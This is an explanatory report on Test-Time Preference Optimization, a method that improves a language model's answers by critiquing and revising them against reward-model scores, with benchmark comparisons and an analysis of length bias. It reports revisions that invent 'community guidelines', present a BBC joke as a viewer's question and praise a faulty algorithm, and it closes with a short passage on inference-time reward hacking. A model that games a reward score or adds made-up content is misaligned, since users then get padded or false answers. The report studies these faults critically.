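# Test-Time Preference Optimization: improving a language model's answers through scored critique and revision

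## What Test-Time Preference Optimization is, and the other methods called TPO

Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO) improves a large language model's answers while the model is in use, without changing its weights, the numbers learned in training. For each question, the language model writes several answers and a second model scores them. The language model then writes a comparison of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers and uses it to write better ones. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Test-Time Preference Optimization* as an alternative to training a model to follow human preferences.

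Preference training is effective, but it fixes the preferences in the model's weights. A developer can still ask for shorter answers in the prompt, but when a preference is hard to put into an instruction, the developer usually has to train the model again. Li and colleagues list new domains, new regulations and changing user needs on their conference poster as reasons for this costly retraining.

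### Preference training and its vocabulary

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large amount of text, which teaches it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then train it on example questions with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting SFT model can follow instructions but has not yet been trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. Li and colleagues call such a model "unaligned", meaning only that it has not had this last stage of training.

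The language model that writes the answers is called the policy model, a term from reinforcement learning. A separate reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Developers train the reward model on pairs of answers in which a person or another AI system has marked the better one. In the usual formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the question, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a negative score does not by itself mean that an answer is bad.

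Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the policy model. The policy model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy. The KL term measures how much the policy differs from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. According to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels.

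Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does without the separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Its loss function works on the preference pairs themselves. Let $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how much more probable an answer is under the policy model than under the reference copy. For each pair the loss is

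$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big).$$

Lowering this loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but like RLHF it trains the preferences into the model's weights.

Best-of-N sampling does not change the model's weights. The policy model writes N answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Its weakness is that it can only return one of those N answers, because it doesn't use the scores to write better ones. TPO adds rounds of revision, and with zero rounds it is the same as best-of-N.

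### Updating the context instead of the weights

Li and colleagues express the contrast with training in two Greek letters. The letter θ stands for the policy model's weights and φ for a "contextual parameter", which is text that the model reads before it answers. The probability of an answer depends on both, $p(y \mid \phi; \theta, x)$. RLHF and DPO adjust θ by gradient descent,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta),$$

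where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\alpha$ the size of each step. TPO holds θ fixed and searches for a φ under which the same weights make high-scoring answers more probable. In practice φ is a prompt that carries written instructions for revising the best answer so far.

Any prompt changes a model's output in this sense, so the notation makes the method look more unusual than it is. TPO is distinctive in how it finds the prompt. It also searches for a new φ from scratch for each question, whereas a trained θ is used for all later questions.

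TPO gets its preferences from a reward model, which has to be trained on preference data beforehand. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that training a reliable one is "itself not an easy task". A developer who wants different preferences can leave the policy model unchanged but needs a reward model that reflects them, and must train one if none exists. Using an existing reward model does save training, because the same one can work with many policy models. Li and colleagues used one reward model for all of theirs.

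### Publication

Yafu Li, Xuyang Hu, Xiaoye Qu, Linjie Li and Yu Cheng posted their preprint on 22 January 2025, listing Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese University of Hong Kong as affiliations. The later poster adds the University of Washington. They presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025, and it appears in volume 267 of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. Their code is public.

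In the abstract of the published version, Li and colleagues credit recent work on test-time scaling, which uses more computation on each answer instead of more training. Their main claim is that after a few rounds of TPO, a 70-billion-parameter SFT model can outperform Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the version of the same base model that Meta trained on preferences.

### Critique and revision before TPO

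TPO combines two lines of earlier work. In the older one, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used this method to make training data. They gave a helpful but unguarded model a prompt designed to draw out a harmful reply, then asked it to criticize the reply according to a written principle and rewrite it to address the criticism. They repeated the cycle with principles drawn at random from a short list, the "constitution". The replies became less harmful with successive revisions, and revisions that followed a written critique were less harmful than revisions made without one. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on the final revisions and trained it further by reinforcement learning with preference labels from an AI, so the improvement was built into the model's weights.

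*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) removed the training step. One model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and revises it using all the earlier drafts and feedback, for at most four rounds in the paper's experiments. Across seven tasks, this improved on a single attempt by an average of about 20 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-4, the share of dialogue responses preferred in the comparison rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. Specific feedback also worked better than generic feedback. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

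In mathematics the method barely helped, raising GPT-4's score from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the model's failure to notice its own errors. On 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain rose above five points when an outside source could tell the model whether its current answer was wrong. This result is the best argument in the earlier literature for adding a second judge, but the outside source knew which answers were wrong, while a reward model only estimates which answers people would like.

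### TextGrad

The other line of work uses written feedback much as ordinary training uses a gradient. The phrase "textual gradient" goes back at least to ProTeGi, a method for improving prompts. According to *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models*, ProTeGi tries a prompt on a small batch of examples, has a language model describe the prompt's flaws, and edits the prompt accordingly.

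*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, preprint June 2024) turned the idea into general software. The journal version, *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature*. TextGrad copies the commands of PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks. The user declares a variable, which can be a prompt, a piece of code or an answer, and supplies a "loss", which can be any evaluation of it. A language model reads the evaluation and explains how to improve the variable; this explanation is the gradient. In another call, the model receives the variable and the criticism and writes a new version. This step replaces the subtraction in gradient descent. The method uses no calculus, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues call differentiation a metaphor. In work on TPO, $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial v$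 therefore means a paragraph of advice about the text $v$.

The notation makes the analogy look closer than it is, because revising a text on written advice can make it worse. A numerical gradient gives the direction in which a loss falls fastest, at least for a small enough step, but a paragraph of advice isn't guaranteed to point towards an improvement.

TextGrad had already revised individual answers at test time to improve them, as TPO does. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had GPT-4o critique and revise its solution three times, then took a majority vote over all the versions. Accuracy rose from 51% to 55%, but the baseline was a single answer, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the critique from that of the vote. On hard programming problems, where the critic also received test results, the completion rate was 36%, compared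 with 23% for a single attempt and 31% for Reflexion, an earlier self-correction method.

Li and colleagues built TPO on this software. They reused two of TextGrad's three prompts, the ones that ask for the gradient and the new version, and wrote their own for the loss. The loss in TextGrad's science experiment is the model's evaluation of a single solution, whereas the loss in TPO is a comparison of two answers. These are the answers with the highest and lowest reward model scores so far, called the chosen and rejected responses.

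That choice of pair is TPO's main addition to the earlier methods. The policy model only has to explain why one draft scored higher than the other, rather than work out for itself which is better, the task at which Self-Refine failed in mathematics. Its explanation is still a guess, because the reward model gives scores without reasons. The critique may praise an answer's accuracy when the answer scored well for its length or layout. The reward model also scores every revision, and TPO returns the highest-scoring answer from all rounds, so a mistaken critique wastes computation but cannot pull the final score below that of the best first draft. Whether a higher score means a better answer depends on the reward model.

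### Other methods with the same abbreviation

At least three other methods in the same field are also called TPO. All three change a model's weights. Their public code repositories are named just "TPO", as is Li and colleagues' repository. In this report, TPO always means Test-Time Preference Optimization.

Triple Preference Optimization trains a policy model on three answers to each prompt, which Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) call gold, preferred and rejected. One part of the loss raises the probability of the gold answer, as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would. The other part widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, as DPO would, but without a reference model. A single training stage replaces the usual sequence of SFT followed by DPO. In one setting they used 40,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers scored by GPT-4. They report gains over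 DPO of up to 7.0 points on Arena-Hard, a test of instruction following, and up to 19.0 on grade-school mathematics problems. The method is easy to confuse with Test-Time Preference Optimization because Li and colleagues also report Arena-Hard scores for Llama and Mistral models.

Tree Preference Optimization trains language models on long chains of reasoning, especially in mathematics. A model that branches at each step of a problem produces a tree of partly overlapping solutions, some of them nearly right. DPO can use these only as pairs of one good and one bad solution. In *TPO*, Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) instead train on the whole ranked list, with ten solutions to each problem that ChatGPT had scored from −100 to 100. They also weight individual steps when comparing two solutions. Steps with identical wording cancel out, while steps that are close in meaning but worded differently count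 for more. With only two solutions and without the extra weights, their ranking loss becomes the DPO loss. They report better results than DPO on four mathematics datasets.

*Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train models that answer questions about images. The method gives extra weight to the tokens whose scores change most when noise corrupts the image.

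Two more recent methods have similar names but shorten them to TTPO. *Test-Time Preference Optimization for Image Restoration* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes from a different group, despite the shared surname and title. Its method repairs damaged pictures by generating candidate versions and steering an image generator towards the preferred ones, without retraining. *TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents Test-Time Policy Optimization, which does update the model's weights at test time. It works on mathematics problems without answer keys, using the model's own majority answer as a provisional label.

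| Method | What it optimizes | Data or signal | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO) | The answer to one question | Reward-model scores of the policy model's own answers | No |
| Triple Preference Optimization | A language model | Gold, preferred and rejected answers | Yes |
| Tree Preference Optimization | A language model, mainly for mathematics | Ranked solutions from a branching search | Yes |
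| Token Preference Optimization | A vision-language model | Answer pairs, with token weights from clean and noisy images | Yes |
| Test-Time Preference Optimization for Image Restoration | One restored image | Candidate images ranked by automatic metrics or people | No |
| Test-Time Policy Optimization | A language model, on the test problems themselves | Majority answers, with no answer key | Yes |

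## How to run it: sampling, scoring, critique and revision

To run TPO, a user needs a policy model, a reward model and three prompt templates. The policy model writes everything, including the critiques, and a short program passes text between the two models. The program keeps every answer with its score in a list called the cache.

### Sampling and scoring

In the notation of Li and colleagues, $x$ is the user's question, $\mathcal{M}$ is the policy model and $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward model. The policy model first writes $N$ answers to the same question, $v_1, \dots, v_N$, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. The reward model scores them, and the program stores the pairs in the cache:

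$$\mathbf{C} = \{(v_i, \mathcal{R}(v_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}.$$

From the cache the program picks the chosen response, $v$, and the rejected response, $\hat{v}$.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the best universities for studying robotics, taken from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 test instructions for chat models. Four answers scored −6.5, −5.2, −0.3 and −3.5, so the third became the chosen response and the first the rejected one. Only the order of the scores matters here, not their sign. The second and fourth answers stay in the cache but are not used in the critique.

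### Writing the critique

The program next inserts the question and the two selected answers into a template, $P_{\mathrm{loss}}$, and gives the result to the policy model. The reply is the textual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,v) \leftarrow \mathcal{M}\big(P_{\mathrm{loss}}(x, v, \hat{v})\big).$$

The template labels one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". It instructs the model to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of each and explain why one was chosen over the other, concisely and without answering the question again. In the robotics example, the model wrote that the chosen response listed five universities, while the rejected response mentioned only one and gave less detail.

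The template doesn't include the scores, so the policy model is given which answer scored higher but not by how much. A gap of 6.2 points, as in the robotics example, looks the same as a gap of 0.1 points. The reward model gives no reasons either, so the policy model has to infer why one answer scored higher.

The published examples show how hard it is to check whether a critique correctly explains why one response outscored the other. Li and colleagues print fifteen examples in an appendix, each with both responses, the critique, the advice and a revision. In twelve, the policy model described the chosen response as more detailed or more comprehensive. But the chosen response was also longer in at least fourteen, so the critiques would fit equally well if the reward model simply favored length. One test, which the paper does not report, would be to swap the two labels and see whether the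 policy model defends the lower-scoring response just as readily.

### Turning the critique into revisions

The textual loss mostly explains a ranking that has already happened. A second template, $P_{\mathrm{grad}}$, asks the policy model to turn it into instructions for improvement. With $g$ for these instructions, the textual gradient that Li and colleagues write as $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial v$, the step is

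$$g \leftarrow \mathcal{M}\big(P_{\mathrm{grad}}(\mathcal{L}(x,v))\big).$$

A third template, $P_{\mathrm{update}}$, asks for new answers that follow the instructions:

$$\{v_{\mathrm{new}}^{(j)}\}_{j=1}^{N} \leftarrow \mathcal{M}\big(P_{\mathrm{update}}(g)\big).$$

The model generates all $N$ revisions, indexed by $j$, from the same filled-in update prompt, which is the contextual parameter φ. The revisions differ only through random sampling, so a mistaken critique affects every revision in that round.

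Read literally, the last formula gives the model advice about an answer but omits the answer itself. TPO takes this template from TextGrad, and the simplified version that Yuksekgonul and colleagues print includes both the current text and the criticisms. Their gradient also includes the context in which the text appeared. Anyone implementing the loop from these formulas should include the chosen response in the update prompt.

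### Repeating the loop

The reward model scores the $N$ revisions, and the program adds them to the cache. It then reselects the best and worst answers from the whole cache, not just the latest round. After at most $D$ rounds, it returns the highest-scoring answer in the cache.

The program never removes anything from the cache, so if $b_t$ is the highest score in it after round $t$, then

$$b_0 \le b_1 \le \dots \le b_D.$$

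Here $b_0$ is the score of the answer that best-of-N would pick from the same first $N$ answers, and $b_D$ is the score of the answer that TPO returns. The guarantee covers only this comparison, so best-of-N could find a higher-scoring answer if it sampled as many answers as TPO writes in all its rounds. The average score of each round's new answers can still fall, as it did when Li and colleagues tried a small model.

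One drawback of selecting from the whole cache is that the worst first draft remains the rejected response in every round if every revision scores above it. In later critiques, the model then compares an increasingly polished answer with the same weak draft, whose faults the answer may no longer share. An implementer could instead take the rejected response from the latest round, but that would differ from the published algorithm.

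### Settings and number of calls

Li and colleagues generate text at a temperature of 0.7 and a top_p of 0.95. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and values below 1 favor the more probable tokens. This top_p setting limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Sampling needs some randomness because a model that always chose the most probable token would write essentially the same answer five times, leaving nothing to compare.

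The default width is $N = 5$. For the benchmark tests the depth is $D = 2$, a setting written D2-N5, which requires the following work for each question:

| Stage | Texts written by the policy model | Answers scored by the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 | 5 |
| Round 1, textual loss and gradient | 2 | 0 |
| Round 1, revisions | 5 | 5 |
| Round 2, textual loss and gradient | 2 | 0 |
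| Round 2, revisions | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 15 |

The policy model writes $N(D+1)$ answers and $2D$ critiques. Li and colleagues describe D2-N5 as 15 samples, which counts the answers but not the four critiques. Their largest setting, D5-N20, needs 120 answers and 10 critiques.

The waiting time depends on how many steps must run in sequence, as well as on the number of calls. The policy model can write the answers within a round in parallel, but the critique can only be written after those answers are scored, the advice after the critique, and the revisions after the advice. D2-N5 therefore has seven sequential writing stages, and D5-N20 has sixteen. The prompts also get longer, since the critique prompt contains the question and two full answers. For their compute estimate, Li and colleagues set the maximum context length to 4,096 tokens.

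### Choosing the reward model, width, depth and loss prompt

The reward model matters most, because its scores determine which answers are used in the critique and which one the user receives. Li and colleagues used FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 with every policy model, and also tried Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM with their SFT model. Each reward model has its own scale, so scores from different reward models can't be compared.

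A larger width makes a high-scoring answer more likely in each round and tends to widen the gap between the best and worst answers. With a larger depth, the policy model has more chances to act on new scores. Li and colleagues ran up to five rounds and found that the first brought the largest gain. They used two for the benchmarks to balance quality against compute.

The loss prompt is the easiest part to change. Li and colleagues note that a template can include style constraints or other preferences. A user who wants short answers could ask the policy model to judge brevity in its critique, which might make the revisions shorter. But the program would still return the answer with the highest reward model score, so if the reward model scored long answers higher, the user would get a long one.

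To test whether the rejected answer helps, Li and colleagues compared TPO with a baseline they call revision. Its loss prompt contains only the question, the best answer in the cache, and an instruction to describe that answer's strengths and weaknesses. The reward model still selects which answer to revise, whereas Self-Refine has no reward model. The comparison therefore measures the value of showing the policy model a rejected answer and asking why it lost, not the value of having a reward model.

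One published example, on whether frozen yogurt is really yogurt, suggests how a losing answer can help. The rejected response included a warning that frozen yogurt may contain more sugar than ice cream, while the chosen response mentioned only "sweeteners and flavorings". The advice was to add a warning about added sugar, and the revision had one. The model might have added the warning anyway, but the revision baseline would not have shown it the losing answer.

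### A worked example: water in the desert

Li and colleagues illustrate the whole process with the question "How do you get water in the desert?" The chosen response explained five methods: digging wells, collecting rainwater, finding springs or oases, desalinating seawater and harvesting fog. The rejected response was a single sentence about digging a hole or collecting morning dew. The policy model's critique listed range and detail as strengths of the chosen response and oversimplification as a weakness of the rejected one.

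The advice contained four suggestions. The table compares them with the revision.

| Suggestion | What the revision did |
|---|---|
| Add specific examples or case studies | Added one to each of the five methods, such as fog harvesting in Chile's Atacama Desert |
| Discuss the limitations of each method | Added none; the remark that desalination is costly was already in the chosen response |
| Offer further practical tips | Added advice on saving water, including water-efficient appliances and recycling |
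| Give sources or references | Added none |

The policy model carried out two of the four suggestions. Li and colleagues say that the advice recommended examples and limitations and that the revision integrated both, but only the examples are new. The tips on saving water follow the advice almost word for word, but they do little to answer a question about how to get water. The revision is more than 50% longer than the chosen response, yet it leaves out morning dew, a method that only the rejected response mentioned.

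All fifteen revisions in the appendix are longer than the original responses. The appendix doesn't include their scores, so readers can't tell how much the reward model favored the additions. The examples show what kinds of fault can get through, but they are a poor guide to how often each occurs because Li and colleagues selected them as illustrations.

### Faults in the published examples

One example asks for an algorithm to remove color spill, the tint that a green screen leaves on the person filmed in front of it. The chosen response gave ten steps. The policy model advised adding a section on testing, discussing limitations and unusual cases, and illustrating the intermediate steps. In the revision, it left all ten steps unchanged and copied this advice, which was meant for itself, into a new paragraph addressed to the reader, including the instruction to "discuss potential limitations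 and edge cases" and the remark that illustrations "would be helpful".

The algorithm has a more serious error, which neither the critique nor the advice mentions. It builds a map with a value $s$ between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where a high value marks spill. It then calculates the new color as

$$p_{\mathrm{new}} = (1-s)\,p + s\,c,$$

where $p$ is the pixel's old color and $c$ is the color of the screen. Where $s$ is 1, the result is pure screen color, so the method adds green to exactly the pixels that already have too much of it. The rejected response subtracted the screen color instead. That is crude, because it would turn the affected pixels nearly black, but it at least removes the green. The reward model had scored the wrong algorithm higher, and the policy model then praised the faulty averaging step as a strength. A critique that starts from the reward model's ranking can end up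 defending the reward model's mistake.

Another example concerns the BBC's April Fools' Day broadcast of 1957, which showed a Swiss family harvesting spaghetti from trees. The policy model criticized the rejected response for not stating that the broadcast was a hoax, although that response had called it "a fake news report" and given the date, 1 April. The model then advised describing the public's reaction and adding a quotation from someone involved. In the revision, a viewer is quoted asking whether to stand "a sprig of spaghetti" in some canned tomato sauce and trust to luck.

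The quotation is real, but the policy model presented it as a viewer's sincere question when it was the BBC's joke. According to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Swiss Spaghetti Harvest*, BBC operators gave it as their standard reply to callers who wanted to grow their own spaghetti tree. swissinfo.ch's *Swiss spaghetti hoax still the pick of the crop* also attributes the line to the BBC, though only as something the broadcaster "is said to have replied".

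The same revision also mentions people calling the BBC to ask how to grow a spaghetti tree, in almost the same words as the rejected response. Neither the critique nor the advice mentions these calls, so the policy model probably still had the rejected response in its prompt when it revised. That would fit how TextGrad attaches context to its feedback.

TPO has no step for looking up facts, so when the advice is to add a quotation or a case study, the policy model has to supply it from memory. In a similar case, the policy model refused to help a user attack a politician, and the advice included citing community guidelines. The revised answer then included the claim that the request broke "our community guidelines", although neither the question nor the first answers had mentioned any.

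## How its results compare with models aligned by training

To test whether TPO can replace preference training, Li and colleagues applied it to an SFT model and compared the result with two preference-trained models of the same size. The SFT model is Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The first preference-trained model is Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct ("Instruct" below). Li and colleagues trained the second with DPO on about 64,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, they used the SFT model to generate five answers to a question in UltraFeedback, then used the reward model FsfairX to select the best and worst.

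The DPO model is a better comparison than Instruct because it starts from the same SFT model and gets its feedback from the same reward model. The main difference is whether that feedback is used to update the weights or is written into a prompt. Instruct also differs in its training data and methods, which Meta has not fully disclosed.

Li and colleagues also ran TPO on Instruct itself and on Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409, a preference-trained model with 22 billion parameters. The results are from early 2025, and newer models have long surpassed the 2024 models tested, so the scores are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

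### The six benchmarks

| Benchmark | Items | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | General instructions | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with a version of GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Difficult, mostly technical requests | Win rate against an early GPT-4, with a language model as judge |
| HH-RLHF | 500 | Conversations that test helpfulness and harmlessness | Average FsfairX score |
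| BeaverTails | 700 | Questions that invite harmful answers | Average FsfairX score |
| XSTest | 450 | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful | Percentage correctly refused or answered, according to a classifier |
| MATH-500 | 500 | Competition mathematics | Percentage of correct answers |

The table below gives both AlpacaEval 2 win rates, the raw one and the one that corrects for answer length. TPO ran at D2-N5 unless the row lists a different setting, and "Tulu RM" is the second reward model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM.

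| Model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 | XSTest | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 16.8 | 27.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 87.8 | −4.1 | −7.2 |
| SFT + TPO (FsfairX) | 40.5 | 33.0 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 90.4 | −0.6 | −4.8 |
| SFT + TPO (Tulu RM) | 39.5 | 33.2 | 70.5 | 70.0 | 89.8 | 0.1 | −4.1 |
| SFT + TPO (FsfairX, D5-N20) | 55.7 | 37.8 | 77.5 | 71.8 | 89.6 | 0.4 | −4.1 |
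| DPO | 23.1 | 32.3 | 50.4 | 63.4 | 89.8 | −2.8 | −6.7 |
| Instruct | 34.9 | 36.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 | 88.7 | −0.5 | −6.4 |
| Instruct + TPO (FsfairX) | 48.5 | 39.1 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 89.6 | 1.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral Small | 38.5 | 45.7 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 87.1 | −0.4 | −5.2 |
| Mistral Small + TPO (FsfairX) | 60.5 | 53.4 | 72.2 | 62.2 | 90.7 | 1.1 | −3.4 |

TPO raised every score of every model it was applied to. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral Small's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 45.7% to 53.4%. Li and colleagues describe this as comparable to GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 50% by definition because it is the benchmark's baseline.

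### Does the SFT model overtake Instruct?

With the Tulu reward model and two rounds of TPO, the SFT model beats Instruct on every measure except length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, where it scores 33.2% against 36.9%. With FsfairX, it also scores slightly below Instruct on HH-RLHF. At D5-N20, it beats Instruct on every measure, but this setting requires 120 answers per question, and its lead on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 is only 0.9 points.

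Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. On MATH-500, the lead of 70.0% over 66.4% is 18 problems out of 500. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of chance variation) is about 2.9 points, so a 3.6-point lead is weak evidence. The 3.7-point deficit on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 is also inconclusive, with a standard error of roughly 2.4 points. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions, but calculating them would require the results for each question.

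On Arena-Hard, by contrast, the lead is 11.5 points, nearly four standard errors. But Li and colleagues report Arena-Hard scores without a correction for length, and that correction makes a large difference on AlpacaEval 2.

### How much of the gain is length?

Language models that act as judges tend to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much this can distort a win rate. They told GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, then compared its answers with the ones it ordinarily gives. Its raw win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give detail.

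Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified notation, the log-odds that a model beats the reference model on instruction $x$ are

$$a + b\tanh(\ell_x) + c\,d_x.$$

Here $a$ stands for the model's overall quality relative to the reference, $\ell_x$ for the difference in length between the two answers, measured in standard deviations, and $d_x$ for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length has less effect. Setting $\ell_x$ to zero and averaging over all 805 instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's two scores moved to 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94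 to 0.98.

With TPO and the Tulu reward model, the SFT model's raw win rate rose by 22.7 points, but its length-controlled rate rose by only 5.4. Before TPO, the length correction raised the model's score by 11.0 points, as expected for answers shorter than the reference model's. After TPO, it lowered the score by 6.3 points, which suggests that the answers had become longer than the reference model's. The same reversal occurred with Instruct and Mistral Small. At D5-N20, the correction subtracted 17.9 points.

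This is an inference from the scores, since Li and colleagues do not tabulate answer lengths, but it fits their published examples, in which every revision is longer than the original. Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Self-Attention Network*, found the same split when they reran the comparison on compressed versions of the models. SFT with TPO had a higher raw win rate than Instruct (20.18% to 18.18%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (17.95% to 21.73%).

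Some of the added length may be useful, because a short answer can leave out things the user needs. The 5.4-point gain that remains after correcting for length is also a real improvement, but it puts TPO only about level with DPO. With FsfairX guiding both methods, the SFT model's corrected score is 33.0% with TPO and 32.3% with DPO, while its raw win rates are 40.5% and 23.1%.

Arena-Hard probably has a similar problem. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They have the judge compare each pair of answers twice, in both orders, so that position doesn't decide the result. They also name answer length as a possible source of bias. It is unknown how much of TPO's 26-point gain on Arena-Hard would remain after correcting for answer length.

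The mathematics results are the best evidence that TPO improves more than style, because a solution gets credit only if its answer is right, regardless of length. With FsfairX, the SFT model gains 9.4 points, about three standard errors, and its 7.8-point lead over the DPO model is also unlikely to be due to chance.

### Giving Instruct the same extra sampling

In the comparison so far, a reward model chose the SFT model's answer to each question from fifteen attempts, while Instruct made only one attempt. A user who can run TPO on the SFT model can also run it on Instruct. The next table shows Instruct's lead over the SFT model when neither used TPO and when both used it at D2-N5 with FsfairX.

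| Benchmark | Instruct's lead without TPO | Instruct's lead with TPO on both |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 18.1 | 8.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 14.9 | −0.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| BeaverTails | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| XSTest | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| MATH-500 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

On Arena-Hard and MATH-500, TPO almost eliminated the gap between the SFT model and Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, Instruct kept about two thirds of its length-controlled lead. The SFT model scored 37.8% even at D5-N20, which was below the 39.1% that Instruct reached at D2-N5 with one eighth as many answers. So preference training still helped with general instructions when both models used the same TPO settings.

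Better preference training helps much more. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute started from the same SFT model, trained it with DPO on a much larger and more carefully chosen set of preference data, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the model's score rose from 26.3% to 49.6% after DPO and 49.8% after reinforcement learning, while Instruct scored 33.4% in the same tests. The Tülu model's mathematics score rose from 53.7% to 62.3% and then 63.0% over the same two stages.

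The Allen Institute's test settings differ somewhat from those of Li and colleagues, so the gains are more comparable than the scores. DPO at the Allen Institute added 23.3 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. TPO added 5.2 points at D2-N5 and 10.0 at D5-N20, and the DPO model that Li and colleagues trained gained only 4.5. Their DPO baseline allows a fair comparison of two ways to use one reward model, but it falls well short of what DPO can do with better data. The finished Tülu 3 model was already public when Li and colleagues posted their preprint, and it would have been harder to beat than either of the two models they chose.

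The two approaches look much closer in mathematics. DPO at the Allen Institute added 8.6 points and TPO added 9.4, although on different sets of problems. The DPO training also lowered the model's average score on six safety tests from 94.4 to 88.3, whereas TPO slightly raised the SFT model's score on XSTest. That rise is only about 12 prompts out of 450, so it is better evidence that TPO did no visible harm than that it improved safety.

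### The reward model as judge

HH-RLHF and BeaverTails have no official scoring method. Following earlier work, Li and colleagues report the average score from FsfairX, which is also the reward model that guides most of their TPO runs. The two benchmarks are therefore nearly useless as evidence that those runs improved the answers. TPO returns the answer that FsfairX scores highest out of fifteen, so its average would beat that of single answers even if the revisions were no better than the first drafts. The BeaverTails figure is an average reward score, so a rise from −7.2 to −4.8 doesn't show how many harmful answers became safe.

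The run with the Tulu reward model is a partial check on whether the improvement comes only from exploiting quirks of FsfairX, because FsfairX wasn't used to choose that run's answers. Those answers still had FsfairX scores of 0.1 on HH-RLHF and −4.1 on BeaverTails, compared with −0.6 and −4.8 for answers chosen using FsfairX, so the improvement isn't just a product of those quirks. Oddly, optimizing for a different reward model produced higher FsfairX scores than optimizing for FsfairX directly, and Li and colleagues offer no explanation. The Tulu reward model may have led to critiques that pushed the revisions further towards qualities that both reward models score highly.

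Both reward models may favor long answers, so agreement between them does not rule out a length bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) reports that even a simple length penalty made reward models noticeably more accurate at identifying the better of two answers, and that more refined corrections helped nearly all the models tested.

Optimizing too hard against an imperfect score can also make answers worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, as selection becomes stronger in best-of-N and related methods, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the turning point is called the hacking threshold. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example from grade-school mathematics, where the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rose with N and then fell.

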